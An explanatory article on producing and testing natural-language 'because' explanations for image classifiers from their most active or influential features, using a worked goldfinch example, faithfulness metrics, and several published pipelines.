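# Explaining image classifications in words from the most active features, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

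## What a "because" sentence about a classifier claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with constants adjusted by training on labelled pictures. The label comes without a reason, and inspecting the arithmetic does not reveal one, since even a small network has millions of constants. One line of research therefore attaches a short sentence to the label, such as "This is a goldfinch because 1) it has yellow plumage; 2) it has black wings". The sentence follows a template with one slot for the class and others for phrases. Each phrase stands for a number inside the network that was large, or that contributed a lot to the label, when the network processed that picture.

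A "because" sentence matters most when the label is wrong. In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) describe a classifier that labelled a photograph of a leatherback turtle "volcano". Their method produced a sentence that mentioned a bright red glow and lava flows, and they infer from it that the classifier handles colour shifts poorly. If the glow had little to do with the label, that inference would be unsupported, and a developer who acted on the sentence would fix the wrong problem.

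### From a picture to a score for each class

A colour picture enters the network as three numbers per pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Successive layers transform this list into a much shorter one, often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, each of which responds to some pattern. These numbers are called features, and a feature's value on a given picture is its activation.

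The last layer turns features into scores. In the notation of Sammani and Deligiannis, an encoder maps the picture to a feature vector *f*, the last layer holds a table of weights *W* with one column for each class, and the predicted class is the one for which the product of *f* and *W* is largest. The weights stay fixed after training; only the features change from picture to picture. For a class *c*, with *a*(*i*) for the activation of feature *i* and *w*(*c*, *i*) for its weight, the raw score or logit is

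logit(*c*) = Σ *w*(*c*, *i*) × *a*(*i*), summed over all features *i*.

Each product in the sum is the contribution of one feature to one class. Many last layers also add a constant for each class, which does not depend on any feature. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all classes.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The imaginary classifier has six features, and the photograph is of a goldfinch on a thistle.

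| Feature | Activation | Weight for goldfinch | Contribution to goldfinch | Contribution to yellow warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow plumage | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| black wings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| conical beak | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| thistle | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| branch | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| blue sky | 2.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| **Logit** | | | **6.1** | **4.07** |

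The goldfinch logit is 2.03 higher than the warbler logit. If these were the only two classes, that margin would give goldfinch a probability of about 88%. Yellow plumage contributes nearly half of the goldfinch logit, but it adds slightly more to the logit for the warbler, which is also yellow.

### What can fill the slots

The simplest thing to put in a slot is a neuron, one of the numbers that a layer already computes. In a convolutional network, a small filter slides over the picture and gives a response at every position. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, count such a filter as a neuron in the broader sense. Nobody chose what a neuron should respond to, so someone has to name what it responds to afterwards, and a good name may not exist. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the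 Linear Representation Hypothesis*, link this to the idea that networks represent more patterns than they have neurons by giving the patterns overlapping directions in the space of activations.

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search by fixing the names first. One of its layers has a unit for each concept on a list, such as wing colour, and the rest of the network computes the class from those units alone. As Lee and colleagues explain, the original design needs training pictures with concept labels as well as class labels. Later designs take the list from a dictionary or a language model and score each concept with CLIP, a model that measures how similar a picture is to a text by mapping both into one space. In both cases, the name is only what the designers intended the unit to represent, and the unit's score can carry information about the class that the name does not cover, a problem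 known as leakage.

Sparse autoencoders start from an existing layer, like neurons, but rewrite it in the hope of getting cleaner units. The autoencoder is a second, small network with two halves. In the formulation of Chiaburu and colleagues, the encoder takes a vector *h* of activations and computes

*z* = σ(*W*enc(*h* − *b*pre) + *b*enc),

where *W*enc is a table of learned weights, the two *b* terms are constants, and σ is a function such as one that sets negative values to zero. The result *z* is longer than *h*, though training pushes most of its entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the layer as *ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*pre, which is a constant plus a sum of a few directions *d*(*k*), one for each active unit.

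Suppose that *h* is the vector that enters the last layer. Some algebra then gives these units contributions of the same kind as in the goldfinch table. With *w*(*c*) for the weights of class *c*,

logit(*c*) = Σ *z*(*k*) × [*w*(*c*) · *d*(*k*)] + *w*(*c*) · *b*pre + *w*(*c*) · (*h* − *ĥ*).

The bracket acts as the weight of unit *k*. The last term comes from the error in rebuilding the layer, and no phrase in the sentence accounts for it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes this term by running the classifier on the rebuilt layer, so that the units' contributions add up to the logit exactly. It also builds the classifier from special layers that keep the sum exact for features deep inside the network. In its example of a school bus, an early feature for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the logit. The sum is exact for the rebuilt classifier, but an explanation of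 the original one would still have the error term.

A sparse autoencoder's units need not match human words. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that even when the autoencoder rebuilds a layer well from few units with nearly perpendicular directions, there is no theoretical guarantee that a person would recognise what the units respond to.

### Four claims in one sentence

Whichever kind of feature fills the slots, "This is a goldfinch because 1) it has yellow plumage; 2) it has black wings" amounts to four claims:

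1. Two particular features were active on this photograph.
2. "Yellow plumage" and "black wings" are correct names for them.
3. Both features counted towards goldfinch.
4. No other feature counted enough to need a mention.

The claim that the features were active is the easiest to get right, because software can read the activations directly and a fixed template cannot distort them. Errors are more likely when a language model writes the explanation. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a pipeline that picks the ten most influential neurons of a small classifier, attaches a phrase and a rough position to each, and has GPT-4 turn this record into prose. Human raters found that 8% of the texts contained information with no basis in the record.

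A feature's name can be wrong even when its contribution is measured correctly. One of the pipeline's texts explains the label "lakeside" by water in the lower half of the picture and "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half. The word "volcanoes" presumably comes from a name given to some neuron on the basis of other pictures. In the invented example, suppose that the feature called "black wings" really responds to any dark patch with a hard edge. Its contribution of 1.8 is then still correct, but the sentence is wrong. Wojciechowski and colleagues list two separate limits of their method, that the tool that names the neurons can be wrong and that the tool that scores their influence can be wrong. Features are usually named by looking at the pictures that activate them most. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), this works for features tied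 to one spot in the picture and may fail for others.

A highly active feature may add little to the class's logit, or even lower it. Branch has the highest activation in the table and adds almost nothing to the goldfinch logit, while blue sky has the second-highest and lowers it. A feature can also count towards a class without being part of the object. *LLEXICORP* (2025), a system that explains convolutional networks to lay users, includes two real cases of this: leaves and stems behind an American chameleon, and French fries next to a cheeseburger. The thistle is a similar case for the goldfinch. Its contribution of 0.6 is small but real, so a sentence that mentioned it would say something true about the classifier, even if it seemed odd as a description of a bird.

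A "because" sentence usually implies, without stating it, that nothing important is missing. The two phrases in the goldfinch sentence cover contributions of 4.8. The beak, the thistle and the branch add another 1.8, and the sky subtracts 0.5. How much a sentence may leave out depends on how long the list should be, but some ways of presenting the list hide the omission. *CBX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models grade explanations from concept bottleneck models, shows the graders the top five concepts with their activations rescaled to a common sum. With the same rescaling, the two named contributions would become 62.5% and 37.5%, and nobody could tell that there were four other features. Prose can leave things out too. Wojciechowski and colleagues told a language model to summarise, and raters found omissions in 44% of its texts.

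### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging such sentences, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which took up the distinction from earlier writers. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal.

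The goldfinch sentence can easily be plausible without being faithful. A field guide would list yellow plumage and black wings, so a bird lover will find the sentence convincing even if someone copied it from the guide without examining the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar real method, which trains a text generator on explanations written by people. They think that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score for the real one.

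The gap also shows up in measurements, although the clearest early ones concern text. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared ways of finding the words that influenced how a classifier labelled a film review. One used the network's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each word. Another was LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's output on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But deleting the words that LIME picked lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129, so the method that agreed better with people picked words that mattered less to the classifier.

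### Why every test of faithfulness is a proxy

There is no correct list of a classifier's reasons to compare an explanation with. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". The arithmetic of the last layer is exact, but it gives only the contributions of numbered features. It does not show which words describe those features or what in the picture activated them. Researchers therefore test for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful, and every such test rests on an assumption. Some tests assume that two models with the same predictions reason the same way, and others assume that a model reasons the same way on similar inputs. Tests that delete the important parts of an input assume that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions. They expect nearly every method to fail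 a strict test somewhere, so they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree.

The two best-known proxies work by deletion. DeYoung and colleagues define them for the probability *m* that a model gives to its predicted class, where *x* is the input and *r* is the evidence that the explanation names:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

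High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's score for its prediction drops sharply when the evidence is removed. Sufficiency measures how much that score drops when only the evidence is kept, so a low number is the good result, despite the name. The paper that introduced both measures presented them as simple first attempts and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

In the goldfinch example, a feature is deleted by setting its activation to zero. Deleting yellow plumage and black wings lowers the goldfinch logit to 1.3 and the warbler logit to 0.57. The probability of goldfinch drops from 88% to 67%, so comprehensiveness is 0.21. Keeping only those two features gives a probability of 79% and a sufficiency of 0.10. A rival sentence names black wings and the conical beak. Deleting those two features flips the predicted class to warbler and gives a higher comprehensiveness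 of 0.45. However, the original sentence does better when measured by the fall in the goldfinch logit, which is 4.8 for the original and 2.7 for the rival. Which sentence ranks higher therefore depends on whether the test measures the score for goldfinch or the choice between goldfinch and warbler.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also give conflicting results. Suppose either the plumage or the wings would be enough for a classifier's prediction. A sentence that names only the plumage is then sufficient but has low comprehensiveness, because deleting the plumage changes nothing. If the classifier needs both, the same sentence has high comprehensiveness but is not sufficient. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue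 that this is not just measurement error. An explanation that names some evidence can mean either that the prediction depends on that evidence or that the evidence is enough for the prediction, and the form of the explanation doesn't show which.

Their example comes from American lending, where lenders must by law state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. A common attribution method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. This cannot happen in a purely additive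 last layer like the one in the goldfinch example, but the layers before it are not additive.

Faithfulness metrics often disagree in practice too. On the film reviews of DeYoung and colleagues, word scores based on gradients (how much the output changes with a tiny change in each word's numbers) did better than attention on comprehensiveness, 0.142 to 0.129, but worse on sufficiency, 0.112 to 0.097, where lower is better. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between the rankings from some faithfulness metrics, but none between two other metrics and the rest. Measures of whether a feature has a clear meaning also disagree. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the established measures for sparse autoencoders on images and found that they did not correlate with each other or with a score that tests how well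 a verbal description of a unit predicts its activations.

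## From active features to a sentence

The sentences scored with these metrics are produced in four or five steps. Software picks a layer of the classifier, ranks that layer's features for the picture, and looks up a name for each of the top ones. It may also note where in the picture each feature responded. A template or a language model then turns the names into a sentence. *Network Analysis for Explanation* (Kuwajima and Tanaka, 2017) describes an early system of this kind for CaffeNet, a classifier from the first years of deep learning. The system's output has the same numbered form as the goldfinch sentence.

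### Picking a layer

Kuwajima and Tanaka read their features from CaffeNet's last convolutional layer, because earlier research had found that people recognise and agree on the patterns there more readily. The layer's 256 filters each give a response at 13 by 13 positions, and the system keeps only each filter's largest response. Three more layers lie between these features and the class scores, so no single weight connects a feature to a class, and the one-step multiplication used in the goldfinch table does not work.

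Many later systems use the penultimate layer because its features go straight into the last one. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also favour it because features nearer the input respond mainly to things like colour and texture, which the classifier needs but which tell people little about its decision.

### Ranking the features

The simplest rule is to pick the features with the highest activations. On the goldfinch photograph, these are branch (3.0) and blue sky (2.5), so a sentence with two slots would read "This is a goldfinch because 1) it has a branch; 2) it has blue sky". But the branch feature barely counts towards goldfinch, and the blue sky feature counts against it.

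Kuwajima and Tanaka corrected this rule in two ways. They divided each activation by the feature's average over the training pictures, because some features are highly active on almost every picture. If branch averages 3.0 and black wings 0.5, the branch feature is at about its usual level in this photograph, while the wings feature is at three times its usual level. They also counted how often each feature was strongly active on 100 training pictures of each class. Their system shows at most three features, all of which must be active on the current picture and among the most frequent for the predicted class. The count replaces the missing weight, but not very well. If goldfinch photographs tend to have more blue sky than other pictures, blue sky can pass both filters even if it lowers the goldfinch score.

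Ranking by contribution uses the weights themselves. It puts yellow plumage (3.0), black wings (1.8) and conical beak (0.9) first, and blue sky last. For features in earlier layers, the gradient takes the place of the weight: it is the rate at which the logit rises as the feature increases slightly. Ahn, Kim and Kim, in *WWW*, a framework from 2024 for explaining what a classifier responded to, where and why, rank neurons by

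|*a*(*i*) × gradient of the output with respect to *a*(*i*)|.

This estimates how much the output would change if neuron *i* were set to zero. But the absolute value discards the sign. In the goldfinch table, blue sky would rise from last place to fifth, ahead of branch, so a list of the top five features would give blue sky as a reason for goldfinch even though it counted against that class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If feature *j* holds a share *R*(*j*) of the logit, the rule splits that share among the features that feed into *j*, in proportion to what each supplied. Wojciechowski and colleagues give the formula as

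*R*(*i*) = Σ over *j* of [*z*(*i*, *j*) / Σ over *i* of *z*(*i*, *j*)] × *R*(*j*),

where *z*(*i*, *j*) is the activation of feature *i* times the weight that connects it to *j*. Applied to the last layer, this returns the contributions in the goldfinch table. To go one layer further back, suppose that yellow plumage gets its activation of 2.0 from two earlier features, 1.5 from "yellow" and 0.5 from "feather texture". The plumage's relevance of 3.0 then splits into 2.25 for yellow and 0.75 for feather texture. If yellow also supplies 0.4 of the beak's activation of 1.0, it receives another 0.36 from the beak's 0.9, which brings it to 2.61.

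Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average along a path. It starts from a baseline *z*′, often all zeros, and raises all the features together to their actual values *z* in *M* small steps. With *F* for the function that turns features into the class's logit, the score of feature *i* is

(*z*(*i*) − *z*′(*i*)) × (1/*M*) × Σ over *m* = 1 to *M* of [gradient of *F* with respect to feature *i*, at *z*′ + (*m*/*M*)(*z* − *z*′)].

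*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses this score, with a zero baseline and 100 steps, to pick six neurons or six sparse autoencoder units for each prediction.

The averaging helps when a feature's effect levels off. Suppose a logit rises by 1 for each unit of some feature until the feature reaches 3, and then stays flat. On a picture where the feature is at 5, the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is zero too. With integrated gradients and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along three fifths of the path and 0 along the rest, so the score is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is the amount the feature added to the logit. The score depends on the baseline, though, and would be 0 if the baseline were 4.

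Contribution, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give the same ranking in the last layer, where the gradient is the weight. Their rankings can differ in earlier layers, although the plain LRP formula still reduces to activation times gradient if the network only computes weighted sums, sets negative sums to zero and adds no constants. Practical versions of LRP modify the formula, so their results can differ. For a sentence built on the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier, the important choice is therefore whether to use the weights at all.

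### Goldfinch rather than warbler

These rankings explain one class's score, but the label depends on which class scores highest. Adding 10 to every logit would raise every score and leave the label and probabilities unchanged. To explain why the classifier chose goldfinch over yellow warbler, one can subtract each feature's contribution to the warbler score from its contribution to the goldfinch score. The difference for yellow plumage is −0.2, so it drops out of the explanation, and black wings (+1.5) and the conical beak (+0.8) rank highest. The six differences add up to 2.03, which is exactly the margin between the two classes.

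| Place | By activation | By contribution to goldfinch | By contribution, sign ignored | By lead over the warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | branch (3.0) | yellow plumage (3.0) | yellow plumage (3.0) | black wings (+1.5) |
| 2 | blue sky (2.5) | black wings (1.8) | black wings (1.8) | conical beak (+0.8) |
| 3 | yellow plumage (2.0) | conical beak (0.9) | conical beak (0.9) | thistle (+0.48) |
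| 4 | black wings (1.5) | thistle (0.6) | thistle (0.6) | yellow plumage (−0.2) |
| 5 | thistle (1.2) | branch (0.3) | blue sky (0.5) | blue sky (−0.25) |
| 6 | conical beak (1.0) | blue sky (−0.5) | branch (0.3) | branch (−0.3) |

Wings and beak are also the pair whose deletion flipped the label to warbler. The usual template, "This is a goldfinch because ...", doesn't mention a rival, so readers can't tell which of the two questions is being answered. "This is a goldfinch rather than a yellow warbler because ..." would show which subtraction produced the list.

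A contrast needs a rival, and a classifier with a thousand classes offers 999 of them. Against a brown sparrow, yellow plumage would probably return to the top. One solution is to take whichever other class scores highest. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, do this when they test phrases, with the margin

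*m*(*c*) = logit(*c*) − the highest logit among the other classes.

However, they choose the phrases only by the predicted class's logit. A phrase like "yellow plumage", which raises the logits of two classes, could therefore score well in the selection but barely change the margin in the test.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, show how much the reasons for choosing a class can vary with the class it is compared against. They followed a classifier of handwritten digits through its training and related changes in its confidence to changes in its reliance on 32 recurring image patterns. A diagonal stroke at the lower centre and a horizontal one at the upper centre were associated with distinguishing 7 from 6, and a corner shape at the centre right with distinguishing 7 from 2. The digits 1 and 9 share several patterns with 7, and the classifier learned to separate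 them from 7 only later. These associations come from a regression, so the patterns may not have caused the changes in confidence.

### Attaching names

A ranking returns feature numbers, which a person or a program then has to describe in words. Kuwajima and Tanaka had people look at the pictures that activated each feature and write down what they saw. When a feature responded to several things, the system joined their names with "or". For example, the first reason listed for labelling one photograph an ambulance is "it has rubber tires or heads of birds".

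The odd pairing is informative because it shows that one feature responds to both tyres and birds. But "or" makes the sentence true of the picture if any of the alternatives is present, so each name an annotator adds makes the reason less specific and harder to refute. The first reason for a tabby cat in the same paper lists four alternatives, from leopard patterns to two-tone brown and white.

Ahn and colleagues automate the naming. Their system takes the pictures that activate a neuron most and uses CLIP to compare them with a list of words, such as the roughly 80,000 nouns in the WordNet dictionary. It subtracts the similarity to an empty phrase like "a photo of" from each word's similarity, so that only the word itself counts. It then keeps every word that scores above a set fraction of the best word's score. On a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the most important neuron in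 the penultimate layer received the name "tench", which is also the label to be explained, so a sentence made from that neuron would be circular.

The same framework can also show when the reasons for a prediction are unusual for the class, which the template's "because" sentence does not. It averages each neuron's contribution over many pictures of a class and compares the class's usual top neurons with those of the current picture. For one misclassified photograph, the heat map built from the photograph's top neurons had a similarity of only 0.19 with the map for the predicted class, against 0.47 with the map for the correct class. In the framework's experiment, low similarity was also a better warning of errors than a low top probability.

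### The pipeline of Wojciechowski and colleagues

Wojciechowski and colleagues combined all the steps, including location, in 2024. They explained ResNet-18, the smallest member of a popular family of convolutional networks, which got 41.4% of the validation pictures right in their setup. Their pipeline runs as follows:

1. LRP scores the neurons for the predicted class, and the pipeline keeps the ten with the highest scores (*k* = 10). The authors chose LRP partly because it works on neurons, whereas many well-known methods score pixels or regions of the picture.
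2. MILAN, a tool for describing neurons, finds the training pictures that activate each neuron strongly and generates a short phrase for the pattern they share.
3. The pipeline divides the neuron's response map into a grid of three by three cells and keeps the cells where the response exceeds half of that neuron's maximum.
4. The class, the ten phrases and their positions go into a structured record in JSON, a plain-text format for data.
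5. GPT-4 turns the record into prose, guided by a prompt with instructions and one worked example.

Fixed rules shorten the positions before they enter the record. The top three cells become "entire top", the top six become "upper half", and any more than six active cells become "entire image". The "upper half" covers two thirds of the image and shares its middle row with the "lower half", so two features that a text places in opposite halves may have responded to the same spot. The threshold is relative to each neuron's peak, so a position does not show how strongly the neuron responded.

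As the paper describes it, the record has no field for the LRP scores. Neither GPT-4 nor the reader gets figures showing whether the first of the ten selected neurons counted slightly more than the tenth or fifty times as much.

One explanation of the label "volcano" lists "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava", alongside elements of nature and items with curved and straight features. The gusher resembles MILAN's phrases for neurons, and GPT-4 seems to have added the lava to fit the label. The evidence supports a feature that responds to jets of water, though a reader could easily conclude that the network has a lava detector. Knowing that the feature responds to water is arguably more useful, since it might also respond to a fountain.

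### Fixed template or free rewriting

A template copies the feature names into slots in ranked order, so it adds nothing and omits only the features below the cut-off. The prose is stiff, and the list may include repeated or strange items. A language model produces smoother text, but someone then has to check it against the record of active features.

Wojciechowski and colleagues used raters hired online, who saw the record and the text but not the picture. The researchers compared GPT-4 with an open model, Llama 3 70B, using the same records and prompt.

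| Share of texts that, according to raters, ... | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| contain information absent from the record | 8% | 46% |
| omit important information | 44% | 64% |
| are linguistically correct | 96% | 86% |
| combine positions correctly | 82% | 82% |
| are acceptable overall | 58% | 58% |

The raters accepted the same share of texts from both models, although Llama added unsupported information almost six times as often as the other model. Overall acceptance was therefore a poor measure of whether a text was faithful to its record. The check also covers only the last step of the pipeline, not how the neurons were chosen or named.

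Wojciechowski and colleagues attribute the omissions to the instruction to summarise and to favour readability, but their prompt also tells GPT-4 to leave out any items it decides do not fit the class, and never to mention doing so. The prompt's example is a picture labelled "dentist" with a neuron for animal heads. If LRP ranked that neuron among the ten most influential, then either its name or its score is wrong, or the classifier has learned to associate dentists with something that looks like animal heads. A developer would want to know in any of these cases. The instruction removes the items that make an explanation look implausible, and those are often the ones that reveal a fault. Both models in the comparison are now old. A current one would probably invent less, but it would still leave these items out if it followed the same prompt.

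Merging features changes the meaning of a list even when every word has a basis in it. The prompt asks for related items to appear together, and in the goldfinch example a rewriter might combine thistle (0.6) and branch (0.3) into "plants". Their joint contribution of 0.9 equals the beak's, so "plants" ties for third place, higher than either feature ranked alone. "Plants" also covers grass and leaves, which no feature in the table represents. Anyone testing the sentence by switching off the features it names can't tell which ones "plants" refers to.

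Smoothing can also add reasons that come from general knowledge. The pipeline's text for a coral reef mentions similar colour patterns, "which are common in coral reef environments". The record contains only phrases and positions, so it gives no evidence that the classifier relies on this connection, even if it is true of reefs. Li and colleagues argue that auxiliary models in general, such as GPT and CLIP, compromise faithfulness to the original classifier. Their objection also applies to templates if a model like MILAN supplies the names, although a template limits the problem to those names.

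The template, with each item's contribution printed beside it, is better for testing or debugging a classifier. Rewriting makes more sense for lay readers, as long as the record stays available and the prompt does not tell the language model to hide what looks odd.

### Later systems

Chain-of-Explanation (*CoE*; Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the pipeline to several layers and tries to handle features that respond to more than one thing. It covers 3,840 channels (convolutional filters) in four layers of a large network, ResNet-152. For each channel it collects 15 image patches, and GPT-4o describes each patch in three words, preferring words that fit several patches. A smaller language model then removes near-duplicates such as "barrier" and "fence". According to the supplement to *CoE*, an average of 12.7 to 18.3 distinct meanings per channel remain, depending on the layer, whereas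 many pipelines assign a single phrase.

To explain one picture, the system ranks channels by a form of relevance propagation and keeps about three per layer. For each channel, a language model then selects the meaning that best fits a caption of the picture. GPT-4 writes the final text from the selected words, their relevance values, the caption, the predicted label and the correct label. Building the list of meanings took nine hours and cost $70, and each explanation then takes 20 seconds and costs one cent.

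In one example, the network labelled a tench "mosquito net". The explanation lists "fish" among the top concepts of the second and third layers, and "net", "baby" and "hexagon" in the fourth and last layer. It attributes the error to the net. Unlike the 2024 pipeline, this system gives a channel number and a relevance value for each item, so a reader can trace a word back to a feature. But the system rescales the values within each layer, so the top channel of every layer has a value of 1.0 here, and a reader can't tell from the values whether "net" in the fourth layer mattered more than "fish" in the third.

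Using a caption to select meanings is reasonable if a channel responds to both sharks and burgers and the picture shows a shark. It is riskier if two meanings fit the picture or none is right, because the choice then reflects what is visible and not what activated the channel. This step raised the explanations' average score from 3.25 to 5.06 out of 6 with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 3.34 to 5.04 with human judges. Some of that gain was expected, since a word chosen to match the caption will look accurate to a judge who sees the picture. Another problem is that GPT-4 is given the correct label from the start, which nobody has for a new photograph. With information on whether the prediction was wrong and what the answer should have been, it can easily pick out a feature to blame.

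Ji and colleagues question the assumption, shared by all of these naming tools, that every neuron has a function worth describing. Earlier research found that networks contain redundant neurons, which do not contribute to decisions. A naming tool will still return a phrase for such a neuron, because some pictures always activate it more than others, and an explanation that uses the phrase then gives noise as a reason. Their system therefore filters neurons before naming them. It divides a neuron's activation at the 99th percentile of a set of pictures by its median activation, and sets the neuron aside if the ratio is below about 10. Removing this filter lowered the names' success rate in the team's own test from 86% to 78%.

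However, the filter does not quite match the argument. The ratio measures how selective a neuron is, so a neuron that fires only for thistles would pass even if its weights for every class were close to zero, while one that is moderately active on most pictures could fail despite a large weight. The argument applies most directly to rankings by activation, where a neuron without influence can still rank highly. Contribution and relevance scores for such a neuron are already near zero, but they do not solve the problem of a neuron that influences the label and responds to nothing a short phrase can describe. A template could print "an unnamed feature" with that neuron's contribution, whereas a language model told to drop whatever does not fit would probably leave it out.

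## Choosing phrases by matching them to the classifier's features

Some systems choose phrases from a list of ready-made descriptions, called a phrase bank, instead of naming individual features. They measure how close each phrase is to the classifier's whole feature vector for the picture and give the closest phrases as the reasons. Nobody has to decide what each feature responds to, and a phrase can describe a pattern spread over many features. But because a phrase no longer belongs to a particular feature, the explanation can't show a feature's contribution beside it.

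### Translating features into CLIP's space

CLIP can compare a text with a picture, but only through its own vector for that picture. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple function can translate another model's feature vector into CLIP's. With *f*(*x*) for the classifier's feature vector on picture *x*, the function is

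*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *A f*(*x*) + *b*,

where *A* is a table of learned weights and *b* a list of constants. Mathematicians call such a function affine. To find *A* and *b*, the researchers ran the training pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, through both models and minimised the average squared error over all *N* pictures:

(1/*N*) × Σ over *x* of ‖*A f*(*x*) + *b* − CLIP(*x*)‖².

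This is ordinary linear regression. It needs no captions or concept labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. To get a vector for a phrase, the method puts the phrase into several standard prompts, such as "a photo of ...", runs them through CLIP's text encoder and averages the resulting vectors. It measures how close a phrase is to a picture by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

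Moayeri and colleagues kept the function affine to change the features' meaning as little as possible. A more flexible network might learn to recognise things by itself, and the phrases would then partly describe that network.

The translation works well enough to be useful. Models trained only on ImageNet sorted pictures into 17 broad categories by choosing the closest category name, and some got 85% right without having seen labels for those categories. On a dataset with labelled attributes, the similarities separated pictures with an attribute from pictures without it at a score of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, most models barely beat chance at recognising digits, so a phrase like "the number 7" would be an unreliable reason.

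Mapping the classifier's features to CLIP's vector can also lose some of the classifier's evidence. The regression is fitted to predict CLIP's vector, so a feature that varies independently of everything in that vector gets weights near zero in *A*. The explanation then leaves that feature out, even if it has a large weight for the predicted class. Moayeri and colleagues report that their affine functions often predicted more than 60% of the variation in the target model's vectors. That figure measures how much of the target can be recovered, not how much of the classifier's evidence is kept.

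An affine function can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so that a texture as prominent as a shape in the classifier's vector comes out weaker in CLIP's. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) adds constraints meant to preserve the order of these strengths. CLIP introduces another distortion because its picture vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues use the same kind of affine function and correct for this gap by centring both sets of vectors on their means. They also erase concepts from the classifier's vector to see whether the predicted class changes, because similarity alone cannot show that a concept affected the prediction.

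### Why matching the whole picture returns cushions

The similarity between a phrase and the feature vector does not depend on the weights of the last layer. In the goldfinch example, suppose the translation leaves the six features unchanged and each phrase points exactly along one of them. The similarity of a phrase is then its feature's activation divided by the length of the whole vector, 4.89. Branch gets 0.61, blue sky 0.51, yellow plumage 0.41 and black wings 0.31, so the phrases are again ranked by activation. Changing the last layer so that the label became "yellow warbler" would not affect the similarities.

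Yamauchi and colleagues give an example in which the Text-To-Concept method returned "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat". Cushions may have raised the score for cat, since people often photograph cats on furniture, but the phrase's similarity to the classifier's features gives no evidence about whether they did.

The problem is clearer when one picture has several labels. Yamauchi and colleagues retrained the last layer of their classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose photographs can contain several kinds of object. For each picture, they pooled the phrase banks of all the predicted classes. To explain the label "person" on one photograph, Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". With the pooled bank, it would return the same three phrases for every label on that photograph.

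Moayeri and colleagues mostly had other uses in mind, such as searching picture collections. They also built a concept bottleneck model from the similarities to 28 attributes, which reached 93.8% accuracy on a small dataset. Each phrase has a weight in that model, but the model is a new classifier with a new last layer, so its weights do not explain the original classifier's decisions.

### From text to the classifier's weights

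Sammani and Deligiannis translate in the opposite direction, from text into the space of the classifier's features. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 weight vectors, and each comes with a class name. Those pairs are the entire training set. A text-only encoder called MPNet turns "an image of a tench" into a vector, and a small network learns to turn that vector into the weights for tench. Training takes about ten seconds and minimises

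Σ over classes *c* of [1 − cos(*ŵ*(*c*), *w*(*c*))],

where *ŵ*(*c*) is the network's output and *w*(*c*) the true weight vector. Afterwards, the network can map any text into this space, where the system compares it with a picture's features.

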